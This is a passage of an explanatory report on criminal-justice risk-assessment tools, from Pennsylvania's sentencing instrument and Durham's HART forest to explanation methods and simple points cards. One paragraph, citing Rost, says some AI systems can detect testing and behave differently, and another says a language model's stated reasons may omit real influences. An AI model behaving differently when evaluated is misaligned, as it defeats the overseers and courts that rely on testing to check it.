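The change also extended the dispute to other tools, because counties would write the RNR reports and they used different assessments, some of which covered education, jobs, finances and neighbourhood problems. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that some of these facts were closely linked to race, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The AI Now Institute (2019), in a statement with a centre at New York University's law school, argued that the revisions left the tool's racial bias in place and that the county assessments added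 another source of bias. The public had spent years examining one points card, but the commission now proposed to send judges results from assessments that had not gone through the same hearings. Only one witness, a county's chief public defender, spoke at the August 2019 hearing in Harrisburg, according to WHYY, which also carried the WITF report.

#### The version judges received

The commission approved the tool in September 2019. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, this followed more than three years of hearings, and thousands of people had spoken against such tools. The note in the final version reads "Additional Information Recommended" and no longer names a particular kind of report. Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* still keeps the risk category off the form. Courts had to start using the tool on 1 July 2020, after six months of training.

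A week after the vote, eleven members of the Pennsylvania House introduced *House Bill No. 1799* (2019), which would have repealed the duty to adopt a tool. That duty was still in *42 Pa. Cons. Stat. § 2154.7* in 2026.

The tool seems to have had little effect once in use. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a qualitative study of how judges responded to it, reports that the commission's own first analysis found no effect on sentencing. The study attributes this partly to the changes the commission had made under years of pressure and partly to poor communication with judges. For opponents who feared longer sentences, this was better than what they had expected from the early drafts. But lawmakers had wanted the tool to divert low-risk people from prison, and the finding means it was not doing that either. The study also suggests that the tool may have created extra work for probation staff and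 lengthened detention for defendants awaiting sentence or trial.

### California's Proposition 25

In November 2020, California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. They could only accept or reject the whole plan, whereas witnesses in Pennsylvania could ask for a different cut-off. People who wanted to keep cash bail had reason to vote no, as did people who opposed both bail and risk scores, so the result does not show which part of the plan voters disliked.

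Evidence about such plans was mixed. The Appeal describes a simulation based on New York City arrests, in which replacing judges' bail decisions with a score reduced jailing before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime. In California, however, judges did not always follow the recommendations based on scores. Human Rights Watch found that judges in Santa Cruz County agreed with 84 percent of recommendations to detain someone but only 47 percent of recommendations to release. In Alameda County, judges set bail for three quarters of the defendants rated low risk. A voter who wanted fewer people in jail would have had to predict how judges would behave, which they could not learn by examining the formula.

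### New Zealand's RoC*RoI and the Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand's prison and probation service, the Department of Corrections, introduced a tool called RoC*RoI in 2001. It estimates the chance that someone will be convicted again and imprisoned within five years. According to the NZ Herald, the first version included ethnicity as a factor and gave a Māori person a higher score than a non-Māori person with a similar background and offence.

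Tom Hemopo, a Māori corrections officer, objected, and his superiors warned that he could face discipline if he refused to attend training on the system. In 2002 he brought a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of his iwi, or tribe, Ngāti Kahungunu. The tribunal examines claims that the government has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

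Hemopo argued that the score disadvantaged Māori because it counted ethnicity and could influence sentencing and release. He also challenged a second assessment, MaCRNs, which staff gave only to people who identified as Māori. He said it treated positive parts of Māori culture and family life as causes of crime. He also said the department had not properly consulted Māori about either tool or monitored its effects.

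The department removed ethnicity's effect on the score before the hearing in December 2004, and Hemopo then put less emphasis on that part of his claim. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* says that setting ethnicity to zero reduced accuracy by only 2 percent in an early test. After the department updated the formula with newer data, removing ethnicity caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

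The department took this as evidence that ethnicity does not significantly affect whether a judge imprisons someone who has been convicted again. The finding may support that limited conclusion, but it does not show that the score is unbiased, because criminal records can be a proxy for ethnicity if police arrest Māori more readily for the same conduct.

The tribunal found no evidence that the revised score harmed any Māori person or group, according to its summary in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005). It could not tell whether MaCRNs caused harm because nobody had a reliable way to measure its effects, although it thought MaCRNs was unlikely to lead to longer sentences. But it found that the department had breached the treaty by developing MaCRNs without consulting Māori communities and by failing to monitor it properly. The tribunal thought an independent evaluation of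 MaCRNs was urgent but recommended no remedy because there was no proof of harm.

The tribunal also criticised the lack of consultation over the risk score. In *Assessing risk of re-offending*, Johnston, the department's head of research, quotes the tribunal's finding that this was "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles". Māori claimants could thus establish a breach by showing that officials had not consulted them, but to prove harm they needed data that only the department could collect.

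The department made the most important change to the score, removing ethnicity, while the claim was pending, so the tribunal's findings cannot have caused it. The claim itself may have contributed, but the sources do not establish why the department made the change. A 2017 statement published by Scoop called Hemopo's first claim successful but said it had "resulted in little change". His second claim concerned Māori reoffending in general, and in 2017 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the government had breached its treaty obligations by failing to give priority to reducing the gap between Māori and non-Māori reoffending rates.

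The score later developed a fault that a claim about ethnicity would not have exposed. For people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, it predicted that 45 in 100 would be convicted again and imprisoned within five years, but only about half that many were. Johnston reports that the department re-estimated the weights using data on about 40,000 people released or starting community sentences in 2011, and that outside reviewers checked the work. He says the error was unlikely to have caused injustice because judges do not see the scores at sentencing, though some people may have had to attend programmes they did not need. The department has since invited Māori academics to advise on the tool and monitor its use.

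Members of the public have also asked to see the calculation. The department answered an information request from Joshua Grainger in 2012 and 2013, and Daniel Wilson later asked whether the formula he had received was still current. Old answers to such requests are useful only if someone checks them against later versions of the formula.

### Louisiana's TIGER score and the limits of understanding a formula

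Louisiana is an example of what the public can do when the main problem is the law governing a score's use. The state had used TIGER in parole decisions for six years before the 2024 law made a low rating a condition of parole. In April 2025, ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* reported that Calvin Alexander was denied a parole hearing because of this rule.

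One parole violation that counted against Alexander was about thirty years old. While on parole after a drug conviction in 1994, he had broken the terms by drinking and staying out after curfew. ProPublica reported that past parole violations weigh heavily in TIGER. Alexander said that prisoners had no idea how officials calculated the scores. Publishing the formula would help a prisoner whose file wrongly included someone else's violation, but Alexander admitted his. The formula would have shown him why he was ineligible, but he still would have had no hearing at which to argue that he had changed.

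Critics can also question which facts the tool counts. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that counting work history penalises people who grew up where jobs were scarce. She also objected to counting drug convictions, because black and white Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate but police arrest black people for it more often. Both objections are good reasons to test TIGER for racial disparities.

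Reporters could test one of the claims made by the law's supporters without the formula. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were crowding out prisoners who deserved parole. The parole board's annual reports showed that it heard 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This undermines the claim of a growing burden, though a smaller caseload could still contain many weak applications. The average number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six after the law took effect, but the law also began to require a unanimous vote.

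Several legal scholars have suggested challenging the rule itself under the U.S. Constitution, which forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that Louisiana's law appears to do this to people already in prison, because the chance of parole was traditionally part of their sentence and they cannot lower their scores by behaving well. The state could answer that parole was never guaranteed. A court could decide this dispute without finding any error in TIGER, because the dispute is about what the law took from prisoners.

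For the same reason, a campaign to improve the formula might achieve less than a campaign to restore the parole board's discretion. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked why the state should have a parole board if a score could take away its authority. He and two other former members did not object to TIGER as one factor among many. Letting prisoners with moderate ratings appear before the board again would give Alexander a chance to present his case, even if the formula's weights stayed the same.

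### Whether the public should help to design tools

Eaglin (2017) argues in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* that the public should have a say while developers are still building a sentencing tool. Developers choose the data, define reoffending, select the inputs and set the categories for the results. These choices affect who benefits from the tool and how much risk society tolerates, but developers often make them without guidance from the law. Developers also have reasons to prefer data that are cheap and easy to get, even when the data poorly fit a state's sentencing policy. Eaglin therefore wants developers and governments to make these choices visible and understandable enough for the public to debate.

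Pennsylvania's experience supports her view that such choices are political. Nobody could calculate whether the tool should count sex as a factor or how many false positives were acceptable. Public hearings made the commission give reasons for its answers.

Consultation can also make a tool look more legitimate to people who think courts should never use it. Asking the public where to put the cut-off assumes that there will be one. JustLeadershipUSA's *Statement From JustLeaderhipUSA On Pennsylvania Commission On Sentencing's Consideration* (2018) supported resistance to risk tools at every stage of the criminal justice system, so raising the cut-off from 10 to 12 would not have met the group's objection. The commission could not have abandoned the tool, because the legislature had ordered it to adopt one. When the bar association recommended rejecting the tool, the commission responded by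 redesigning the judge's form.

This is a good reason to be wary of consultations whose outcome is already fixed, but boycotting Pennsylvania's hearings would not have removed the legislature's order. Without the opposition in June 2018, the commission might well have adopted a version that showed judges the risk labels. Opponents failed to stop the tool but probably made it less harmful. They could also seek repeal in the legislature while taking part in the hearings, and some did.

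Eaglin's proposal would work best if the public could reject a tool as well as amend it, and if officials had to consult again before using the score for something new. If the public had been consulted when TIGER's purpose was to direct counselling and job training, they could sensibly have approved it, since a high score would have brought a prisoner more help. The legislature could not have inferred from that approval whether the public also wanted the score used to deny prisoners parole hearings.

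## How more complex models weaken each step

If an agency discloses everything about a points card, including the code, the data behind it and each person's entries, a challenger can check a score in minutes. The same disclosure for a more complex model, even with no trade secrets withheld, may give the challenger a file that a computer can run but nobody can usefully read.

One such model is an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart that sorts people by yes-or-no questions and ends in a prediction, and the ensemble combines the trees' predictions. In a random forest, a common type of ensemble, a computer builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases. Another complex model is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage. An agency could give it a prisoner's case notes and have it write a score.

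| Tool | Correct an input and predict the effect | Recalculate the score | Identify the reasons | Rely on the same version later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points card | Yes, from the card | By hand | Yes, from the points for each answer | Yes, if the challenger keeps the card |
| Regression formula | Yes, with a calculator | With a calculator | Yes, from each input's part of the sum | Yes, if the challenger keeps the weights |
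| Ensemble of trees | Only by rerunning the model | With the model file and software | Only roughly, with a second method | Yes, if the agency keeps the file |
| Model retrained at intervals | Only for the version tested | Only if the agency kept the old version | As for the underlying model, but the reasons may change | No, unless the agency archives each version |
| Language model reading case notes | Only by rerunning it, perhaps many times | Only with the same model, notes, instructions and settings | Unreliably, since its written reasons may be incomplete or wrong | Often not, if an outside supplier runs it |

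An agency can retrain any of these tools. The US Justice Department refitted PATTERN and published new points, so a prisoner could compare the old and new versions by reading two tables. Two versions of a random forest may have no trees in common, and he would learn very little from reading them side by side.

### One false conviction in two kinds of tool

If a points card adds 2 points for a previous conviction for violence, a clerk who records one by mistake makes the person's total 2 points too high, whoever the person is. A lawyer who has dealt with this error once knows its size in every later case.

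Now take an invented forest of three trees, which averages their predictions and rates anyone above 50 percent as high risk:

- Tree 1 gives 20 percent to men of 25 or over. Younger men get 85 percent if they have a conviction for violence and 25 percent if they don't.
- Tree 2 gives 20 percent to men in work. Unemployed men of 25 or over get 50 percent. Younger unemployed men get 70 percent with a conviction for violence and 55 percent without one.
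- Tree 3 gives 20 percent to men of 25 or over. Younger men get 40 percent if they are unemployed and 30 percent if they have a job.

| Man | Risk without the conviction | Risk with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, in work | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Aged 45, unemployed | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Aged 22, in work | 25% | 45% | 20 points |
| Aged 22, unemployed | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

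The false entry makes no difference to either 45-year-old man, because no branch that applies to them uses convictions for violence. It moves the unemployed 22-year-old man into the high-risk category. The effect of a false entry also varies in a regression formula, but a calculator is enough to work it out.

Comparing cases also becomes less useful. Glenn Rodríguez learned how much one COMPAS answer mattered by looking at other prisoners' forms. If this forest had scored him at age 22, he might have seen that a 45-year-old prisoner got the same score with or without the conviction, and wrongly concluded that the error was harmless.

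A person can work through three decision trees by hand, but a real random forest may have hundreds. To find out how an error affected the score, the challenger has to correct the entry and run the whole model again. That requires the model file, software that can run it, and the code that turns a criminal record into the model's inputs. A prisoner is unlikely to have a computer that can do this, and would depend on an expert or the agency.

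### HART, a police forest with 509 trees

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from 2016 to 2021. It sorted people under arrest into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending within two years. Custody officers consulted it when deciding who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. People rated moderate risk were eligible, and people rated high risk were not.

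Statisticians at the University of Cambridge built HART with the force, using about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) lists 34 inputs, most about earlier offending and others about age, gender and area. According to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending*, the model had 509 trees and 4.2 million decision points, or about 8,250 per tree. If the trees were evenly balanced, one person's forecast would depend on about 13 decision points in each tree, or about 6,600 in total.

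Two of the people behind HART, Geoffrey Barnes of Cambridge and Sheena Urwin of Durham Constabulary, co-wrote the 2018 paper, which acknowledged that the force could publish every decision point, but that the details "would require a huge amount of time and effort to fully understand". In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes presented the number of combinations as a strength, since no human could hold them all in mind. But the same limit applies to a suspect's lawyer, who could have received the whole model and still been unable to say why it rated the client high risk.

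Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist for police forces that want to use such tools. It covers whether the force can provide information about how each factor affects the result, and whether it has a data scientist who can explain the tool as a forensic pathologist would explain a finding. The comparison slightly overstates what a data scientist can explain about a random forest. They can describe how the model works and how often it is right, but can give only an approximate account of why it produced one person's rating, whereas a pathologist can point to the injury that supports a conclusion about one body.

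#### The preference for overestimating risk

Developers can train a random forest to miss fewer people who go on to commit serious offences by giving those misses more weight than false positives. The forest then rates more people as high risk. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* cites earlier studies of HART on the tool's "deliberate over-estimation" of people's likelihood of reoffending.

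Such a preference can be reasonable, and the 2018 checklist tells forces to justify it. It is harder to challenge in a forest than on a points card. On a card, officials usually express it by choosing a low cut-off, and a critic can count how many people a higher one would spare. If developers build the preference into a forest's training, it affects every tree. They can disclose the relative weight they gave each kind of error, but a critic may have to train another forest to find out how a different choice would have changed one man's rating.

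Fair Trials, a campaign group, found through an information request that HART had assessed 12,200 people more than 22,000 times. About 15 percent of the assessments (3,292) gave a high rating. Nobody outside the force can tell how many of those ratings would have been moderate without the built-in caution. The force did not release figures on how many people it charged or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment.

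#### Area as a possible proxy

HART did not use ethnicity, and it used only the first four characters of a postcode so that nobody could identify a street. But Fair Trials reports that Durham also bought neighbourhood profiles from the data company Experian, including one labelled "Asian Heritage". A points card would show how many points such a label added. In a random forest, the label might affect some people's scores and not others', so an investigator would have to change it in thousands of records and rerun them to measure its effect.

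A suspect had one promising argument that didn't require understanding the trees. In HART's initial version, officers had to record their own forecast whenever they used the tool, and their forecasts matched the model's only 55.5 percent of the time. A suspect whom the model rated high risk and the officer rated moderate risk could have asked why the model should prevail. However, Fair Trials says it is unclear whether people ever learned that an algorithm had influenced the charges against them.

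### Explanations made after the fact

Few people can follow how a large forest of decision trees reaches a result, so researchers have developed methods that give a simpler account of it afterwards. Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result.

#### Dividing a score among its inputs

The unemployed man of 22 with the false conviction has a risk of 65 percent. To explain this, an analyst first needs someone to compare him with, such as an employed man of 45 with no conviction for violence, whose risk is 20 percent. The analyst then has to account for the difference of 45 percentage points.

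A simple method changes one fact at a time and records how far the score falls. Another common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst starts with the man of 45 and changes him into the man of 22 one fact at a time, in each of the six possible orders. The conviction adds nothing when it comes first or after unemployment alone, 20 points when it comes after youth alone, and 25 points when it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average over the six orders, 11.7 points.

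| Fact | Fall when only this fact changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 35 | 19.2 |
| Conviction for violence | 25 | 11.7 |
| Unemployed | 20 | 14.2 |
| Total | 80 | 45 (before rounding) |

The two methods rank the conviction and unemployment differently, although both calculations are correct and the model has only three trees. The simple method counts the combined effects of several facts more than once, so its total exceeds 45. Shapley values divide those combined effects among the facts, so they add up to 45, but they do not show how the score would change if someone corrected an entry. A lawyer who subtracted the conviction's Shapley value of 11.7 from 65 would get 53.3 percent, conclude that her client would stay in the high category, and perhaps drop the case. But if she reran the model without the conviction, she would get 40 percent.

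The result also depends on whom the analyst compares the man with. If the analyst compares him with another unemployed man of 22 who has no conviction for violence, the conviction accounts for the entire difference in their scores. An agency could therefore make an input look more or less important without misreporting anything.

LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's entries, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. It gives the most influence to the copies closest to the real entries. Analysts decide what counts as close, and a different decision can change the weights in the formula. Because LIME normally generates the copies at random, two runs for the same person can also produce slightly different weights.

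#### Choosing a counterfactual

Any one of three changes would bring the 22-year-old man below the high category. His risk would be 30 percent if he were 25 or over, 45 percent if he had a job, and 40 percent without the false conviction. All three counterfactuals are true, but only the last helps him contest the score. If the agency told him only that he would not have been high risk with a job, he would have advice about the future but would not know that correcting the false conviction would also take him out of the high category.

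The EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that telling a person how different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation. For a complex model, this will help a challenger much more if they can choose which data to change, as Stewart's proposed right to a rerun would allow. A rerun would also be more reliable than an attribution, because it gives the model's actual output for the corrected entries rather than an approximation of how the model works.

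#### What a court can do with an explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors give weak grounds for overturning a decision. Anchors is a similar method that looks for a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce the result. If an explanation shows that an extra conviction lowers a man's predicted risk, most people would suspect a fault, and the model may well be wrong about somebody with a similar record. But the man's correct risk could still be above the cut-off, so the explanation doesn't show that the decision about him was wrong.

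They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an agency to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- An entry is false, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The model ignored a fact about the person that would overturn the decision if the agency took it into account.
- Other models with equally good support give the person a different result.

A false entry is still the simplest ground for a challenge, provided the agency will rerun the model. A person can also point to a fact the model ignored, which requires no access to the model. Similar evidence persuaded Louisiana's parole board to release Alonzo Allen in 2021. Disagreement between models is harder to prove. An expert might train ten random forests on the same records, changing only the random samples, and find that six rate a defendant high and four rate him moderate. If all ten predict equally well overall,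 the agency has no obvious reason to rely on one of the six. But the expert needs the training data, and the judge has to accept that the ten models are equally good. Points cards can disagree in the same way, so this ground can also apply to simpler models.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence. That is less help to prisoners, because the GDPR does not normally govern criminal justice data. Their argument is also theoretical. A judge could reasonably set a score aside on weaker evidence if the agency had a legal duty to show that the score was reliable, as Canada's prison service did in *Ewert*.

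Attributions can still help a court decide what to investigate. If neighbourhood accounts for a large share of many defendants' scores, a judge has a reason to order a test for discrimination, even if the exact share is uncertain. A court that receives an attribution should ask which method produced it, whom the analyst compared the defendant with, and whether another method gives the same answer. It should not treat the attribution as a statement of the model's reasons, comparable to a judge's written reasons for a sentence.

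### Models that change between the decision and the appeal

Durham said it stopped using HART because of the resources needed to "constantly refine and refresh the model" under proper ethical and legal oversight. A model may need retraining to stay accurate as crime, policing or record-keeping changes. But by the time someone challenges a score, retraining may have replaced the model that produced it.

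Suppose a random forest puts a man's risk at 52 percent in March, just above the cut-off for a high rating. The agency retrains the model in June, and in September the new version gives him 47 percent from the same entries. He might say this proves the March rating was wrong. The agency could answer that the new version reflects newer cases and that the old one was the best available at the time. An expert could not settle the dispute if the agency kept only the score, because that would require both versions of the model, the entries as they stood in March and the code that prepared them.

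Hampshire Constabulary and Thames Valley Police have developed separate versions of DARAT, a tool that predicts further harm in the year after a domestic abuse incident. An undated official record, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police*, describes the model as a random forest that was still in development and not yet used for decisions. The forces planned to run it after every new incident and whenever someone changed the details of an existing one. A person's rating could then change because the records changed, the forces retrained the model, or both.

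The forces intended to store each DARAT recommendation in police records in a form that would not change when the model did, which could help a challenger find out what an officer had seen. But they planned to keep the data only while the model was in use, so if someone complained after it was replaced, an expert might no longer be able to test the old result. They had not yet designed an appeals process. They also expected to require stronger evidence from officers to lower a rating than to raise it. That may protect victims, but it disadvantages suspects whose ratings are mistakenly high.

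Retraining can also hide a model's mistakes. A 2017 study of HART warned that if police concentrated on areas the model marked as risky, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would be used to train the next version. A challenger who compared the new predictions with the new arrest records might find a good match, partly because the earlier predictions had influenced the arrests. To test for this, the challenger needs the history of how the model was used as well as its current data. The forces' list of risks for DARAT includes a similar problem.

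### A language model reading case notes

All the tools so far turn a person into a fixed set of entries that a challenger can check one by one, but case notes have no fixed set of entries. Suppose a prisoner's file contains an officer's note that his brother saw him with a knife, but the note belongs in another man's file. Deleting it may not be enough, because later notes may refer to "ongoing concerns about weapons" without giving their source. The challenger has to find every passage that depends on the mistake before anyone can measure its effect.

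Measuring the effect of a false note in a file is also harder. Language models often generate words partly at random, so the same file can produce different scores. An expert might run the original file 50 times and get a high rating 31 times, then run the corrected file 50 times and get a high rating 12 times. This would be good evidence that the false note mattered, but it could not establish whether correcting the note would have changed the rating in the single run that the official used. Fixing the model's settings reduces the variation, but small differences in the file's wording could still affect the result.

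A language model can write out reasons for its score, and a prisoner may find these much easier to answer than a table of Shapley values. But these reasons are another output of the model, and they may cite the prisoner's drug use and omit the influence of his name or dialect. A challenger can test a stated reason by removing the relevant fact from the notes and rerunning the model. If the score barely changes, the stated reason was probably not the important one. The test won't reveal an omitted reason unless the challenger already suspects it.

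Such a model could use helpful information that no form records, like a warden's description of the years a prisoner spent overcoming addiction. That would answer one common objection to fixed questionnaires, but it would also make the score depend on how fully and sympathetically staff write about each prisoner.

According to Rost, disclosure could remedy the secrecy of COMPAS, but some of the most capable recent AI systems can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If a language model did this with case files, experts could obtain the complete model, test it carefully and still get results that differed from those in daily use. Testing on ordinary-looking files would reduce this risk. Rost presents the contrast between COMPAS and recent systems as a hypothesis based on one person's ratings of six oversight arrangements, none of which involves reading case notes.

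The agency may also not control the version of the model it uses. If an outside company runs the model and later withdraws it, the agency cannot repeat an old assessment, even if a court orders it to. An agency could avoid this by running a model whose files it can store and keeping the exact notes and instructions used for each score.

### Michigan's prison classification pilot

It is still unclear how complex Michigan's new tool for choosing prisoners' security levels will be. The state's corrections department plans to begin testing it in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026 and will consider wider use after seeing how it performs, according to the department's announcement, reproduced in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026). Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, has helped to develop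 the tool since 2025.

Michigan holds about 32,000 prisoners and uses four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. Prisoners at higher levels are supervised more closely and have less freedom to move around. Prisoners at lower levels may have more access to job training and higher education. A mistaken rating can therefore affect a person's daily life and preparation for release, even if it does not directly lengthen their sentence.

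The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately, but the announcement does not explain how it measured this. If the old system had an AUC of 0.70, a 30 percent increase would raise it to 0.91, while a 30 percent reduction in wrongly ordered pairs would raise it to 0.79. The department may also have used a different measure. Since the pilot has not begun, the figure is also a forecast of how the tool will perform in real use.

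FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* calls the system artificial intelligence, but the department's announcement does not use that term, list the inputs or identify the type of model. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* product page describes software that applies an agency's existing rules, calculates scores from forms and logs any staff overrides. Such software could run an ordinary points card. The page also says that Recidiviz can suggest changes to a scoring model, but it does not describe Michigan's version, so readers cannot tell from it how complex that version is.

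The pilot will use current data for ongoing reviews, replacing information that staff collect on a schedule. This could help a prisoner whose behaviour has improved, because he would not have to wait for the next scheduled review. But a false misconduct report could also affect a prisoner's classification sooner. If his classification changes again before anyone hears his objection, he will need a dated record of the entries that led to the first change.

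Under the Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification* rule, as it stood in September 2024, a committee appointed by the warden sets most prisoners' security levels. The committee must examine all relevant information and choose the least restrictive level consistent with safety and the rule's other aims. Prisoners may file a grievance if they object to a reclassification. The announcement does not mention any change to these arrangements or explain how much weight the committee will give the new score.

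A prisoner could therefore argue that an entry is false, or that the committee followed the score and ignored other relevant facts. He could ask for the entries, the version of the tool and the result with the disputed entry corrected. He can work out that result himself before filing the grievance if the tool is a published points card, but he will need the department or an outside expert to run it if the tool is a random forest.

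## Deciding whether a simple formula is good enough

Before an agency adopts a random forest or a language model, it should find out how well a points card or regression formula would predict from the same records. If the simple formula does about as well, the agency has little reason to make its scores harder to check. If it does clearly worse, the agency has to weigh the formula's extra mistakes against the value of being able to check its scores, and ask whether anyone would check them. OxRec's formula was public, yet nobody noticed the errors in its software for seven years.

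### How developers build a points card

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, set out a method that someone with basic statistical training can follow:

1. Select. Add inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the predictions, and stop at a small number such as five.
2. Regress. Fit a regression formula to past cases using only those inputs.
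3. Round. Rescale the weights so that the largest equals the most points allowed, then round each to a whole number.

Suppose the regression gives three inputs weights of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20, and the developers allow at most 3 points per input. Dividing each weight by 0.90 and multiplying by 3 gives 3, 1.67 and 0.67, which round to 3, 2 and 1 points on the card. The third input now counts for a third as much as the first, although its regression weight was less than a quarter of the first input's.

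Such distortions usually cost little accuracy, because they mostly reorder people whose scores were already close. Jung and colleagues express the loss in AUC, the measure of how well a tool ranks people, as:

AUC of the card = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full formula) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The term γ is the variance of the errors that simplifying introduces, divided by the variance of the scores among people with the same outcome. If the errors are typically half as large as the spread of those scores, γ is 0.25, and an AUC of 0.75 falls only to 0.73. The equation assumes that the errors are random. They aren't random when the formula leaves out a fact that matters a great deal for a few people, such as severe mental illness in OxRec, because the omission pushes all those people's scores in the same direction.

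A computer can also search for the best whole-number points directly. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, introduced a program that looks for the card with the lowest value of:

share of wrong predictions + C × number of inputs used

The developers choose C, which is the accuracy they would give up to remove one input. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, made C too small to sacrifice any accuracy and limited each card to eight inputs worth between −10 and 10 points. One of their cards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

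| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 2 |
| An earlier arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No earlier arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The card predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. A man of 45 with six earlier arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, scores 2. If the misdemeanour arrest belongs to someone else, his score drops to 1 and the card no longer predicts an arrest. The card correctly flagged 77 percent of the people who were later arrested, but it also wrongly flagged 45 percent of those who were not. It might be good enough for deciding whom to interview about support after release, but it would be a poor reason to keep someone in prison.

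The search took up to four hours per card, while rounding is almost instant. Jung and colleagues compared the two methods on 22 public datasets, and both were right 86 percent of the time on average. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can still damage calibration, so an agency that wants to quote a percentage for each total score should test those percentages separately. The paper also describes a version of the search designed to produce reliable probabilities.

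*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) used that version on records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida. One Kentucky card adds a point at two earlier arrests, another at three and another at five, so the score depends only on the number of earlier arrests. For each of two other kinds of reoffending in Kentucky, the researchers built a card five times from overlapping parts of the data and got the same card every time. This consistency makes it harder for a defendant to argue that an equally good card would have rated him differently, although another type of model might have.

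### A bail checklist with two inputs

Jung and colleagues tested their approach by predicting whether defendants released without bail would miss a court date, using 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from 2010 to 2015 in a large American city. They picked this checklist's two inputs themselves, because researchers already knew that both predicted missed dates well.

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
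|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible rule is to release everyone who scores below 10.5. Judges would then set bail for people under 26 who had missed one court date, people aged 26 to 30 who had missed two, and people aged 31 to 50 who had missed three. They would release everyone over 50. Any defendant can see whether a wrongly recorded missed date changes the decision, and anyone can ask whether a 25-year-old and a 26-year-old with the same record should be treated differently.

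Judges had released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 percent of all defendants missed a court date. The researchers estimated that if judges followed the checklist, they would release 84 percent without bail, and 13.6 percent of all defendants would miss a court date. In every 10,000 cases, judges would release about 1,500 more people without bail, and about 30 more defendants would miss court. A random forest with 1,000 trees and 64 inputs did almost exactly as well as the checklist at every cut-off.

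These figures are partly estimates, because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if a judge had released him instead of setting bail. The researchers filled the gaps with a regression based on similar defendants. But judges may have noticed something about a defendant that the records omit. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that tripled a defendant's odds of release and either tripled his odds of missing court or cut them to a third. The estimated rate of missed dates typically moved by about one percentage point, which is small but larger than the 0.3-point increase they had predicted. The regression may also have hidden some of the forest's advantage, since it can miss patterns that a forest finds.

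The result is also limited to non-violent cases and missed court dates. The law in that city did not let judges consider danger to the public when setting bail, so an agency elsewhere cannot use the study to judge whether two inputs would predict violence. The study did not test how judges would use the checklist either. In Alameda County, judges set bail for most defendants whom a tool rated low risk.

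### How much accuracy a simple formula gives up

Zeng and colleagues compared nine methods on the records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 American states in 1994. They kept a third of the records for testing. The table gives the AUC of four methods, including boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

| Arrest within three years for | Share arrested | Points card | Regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
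|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

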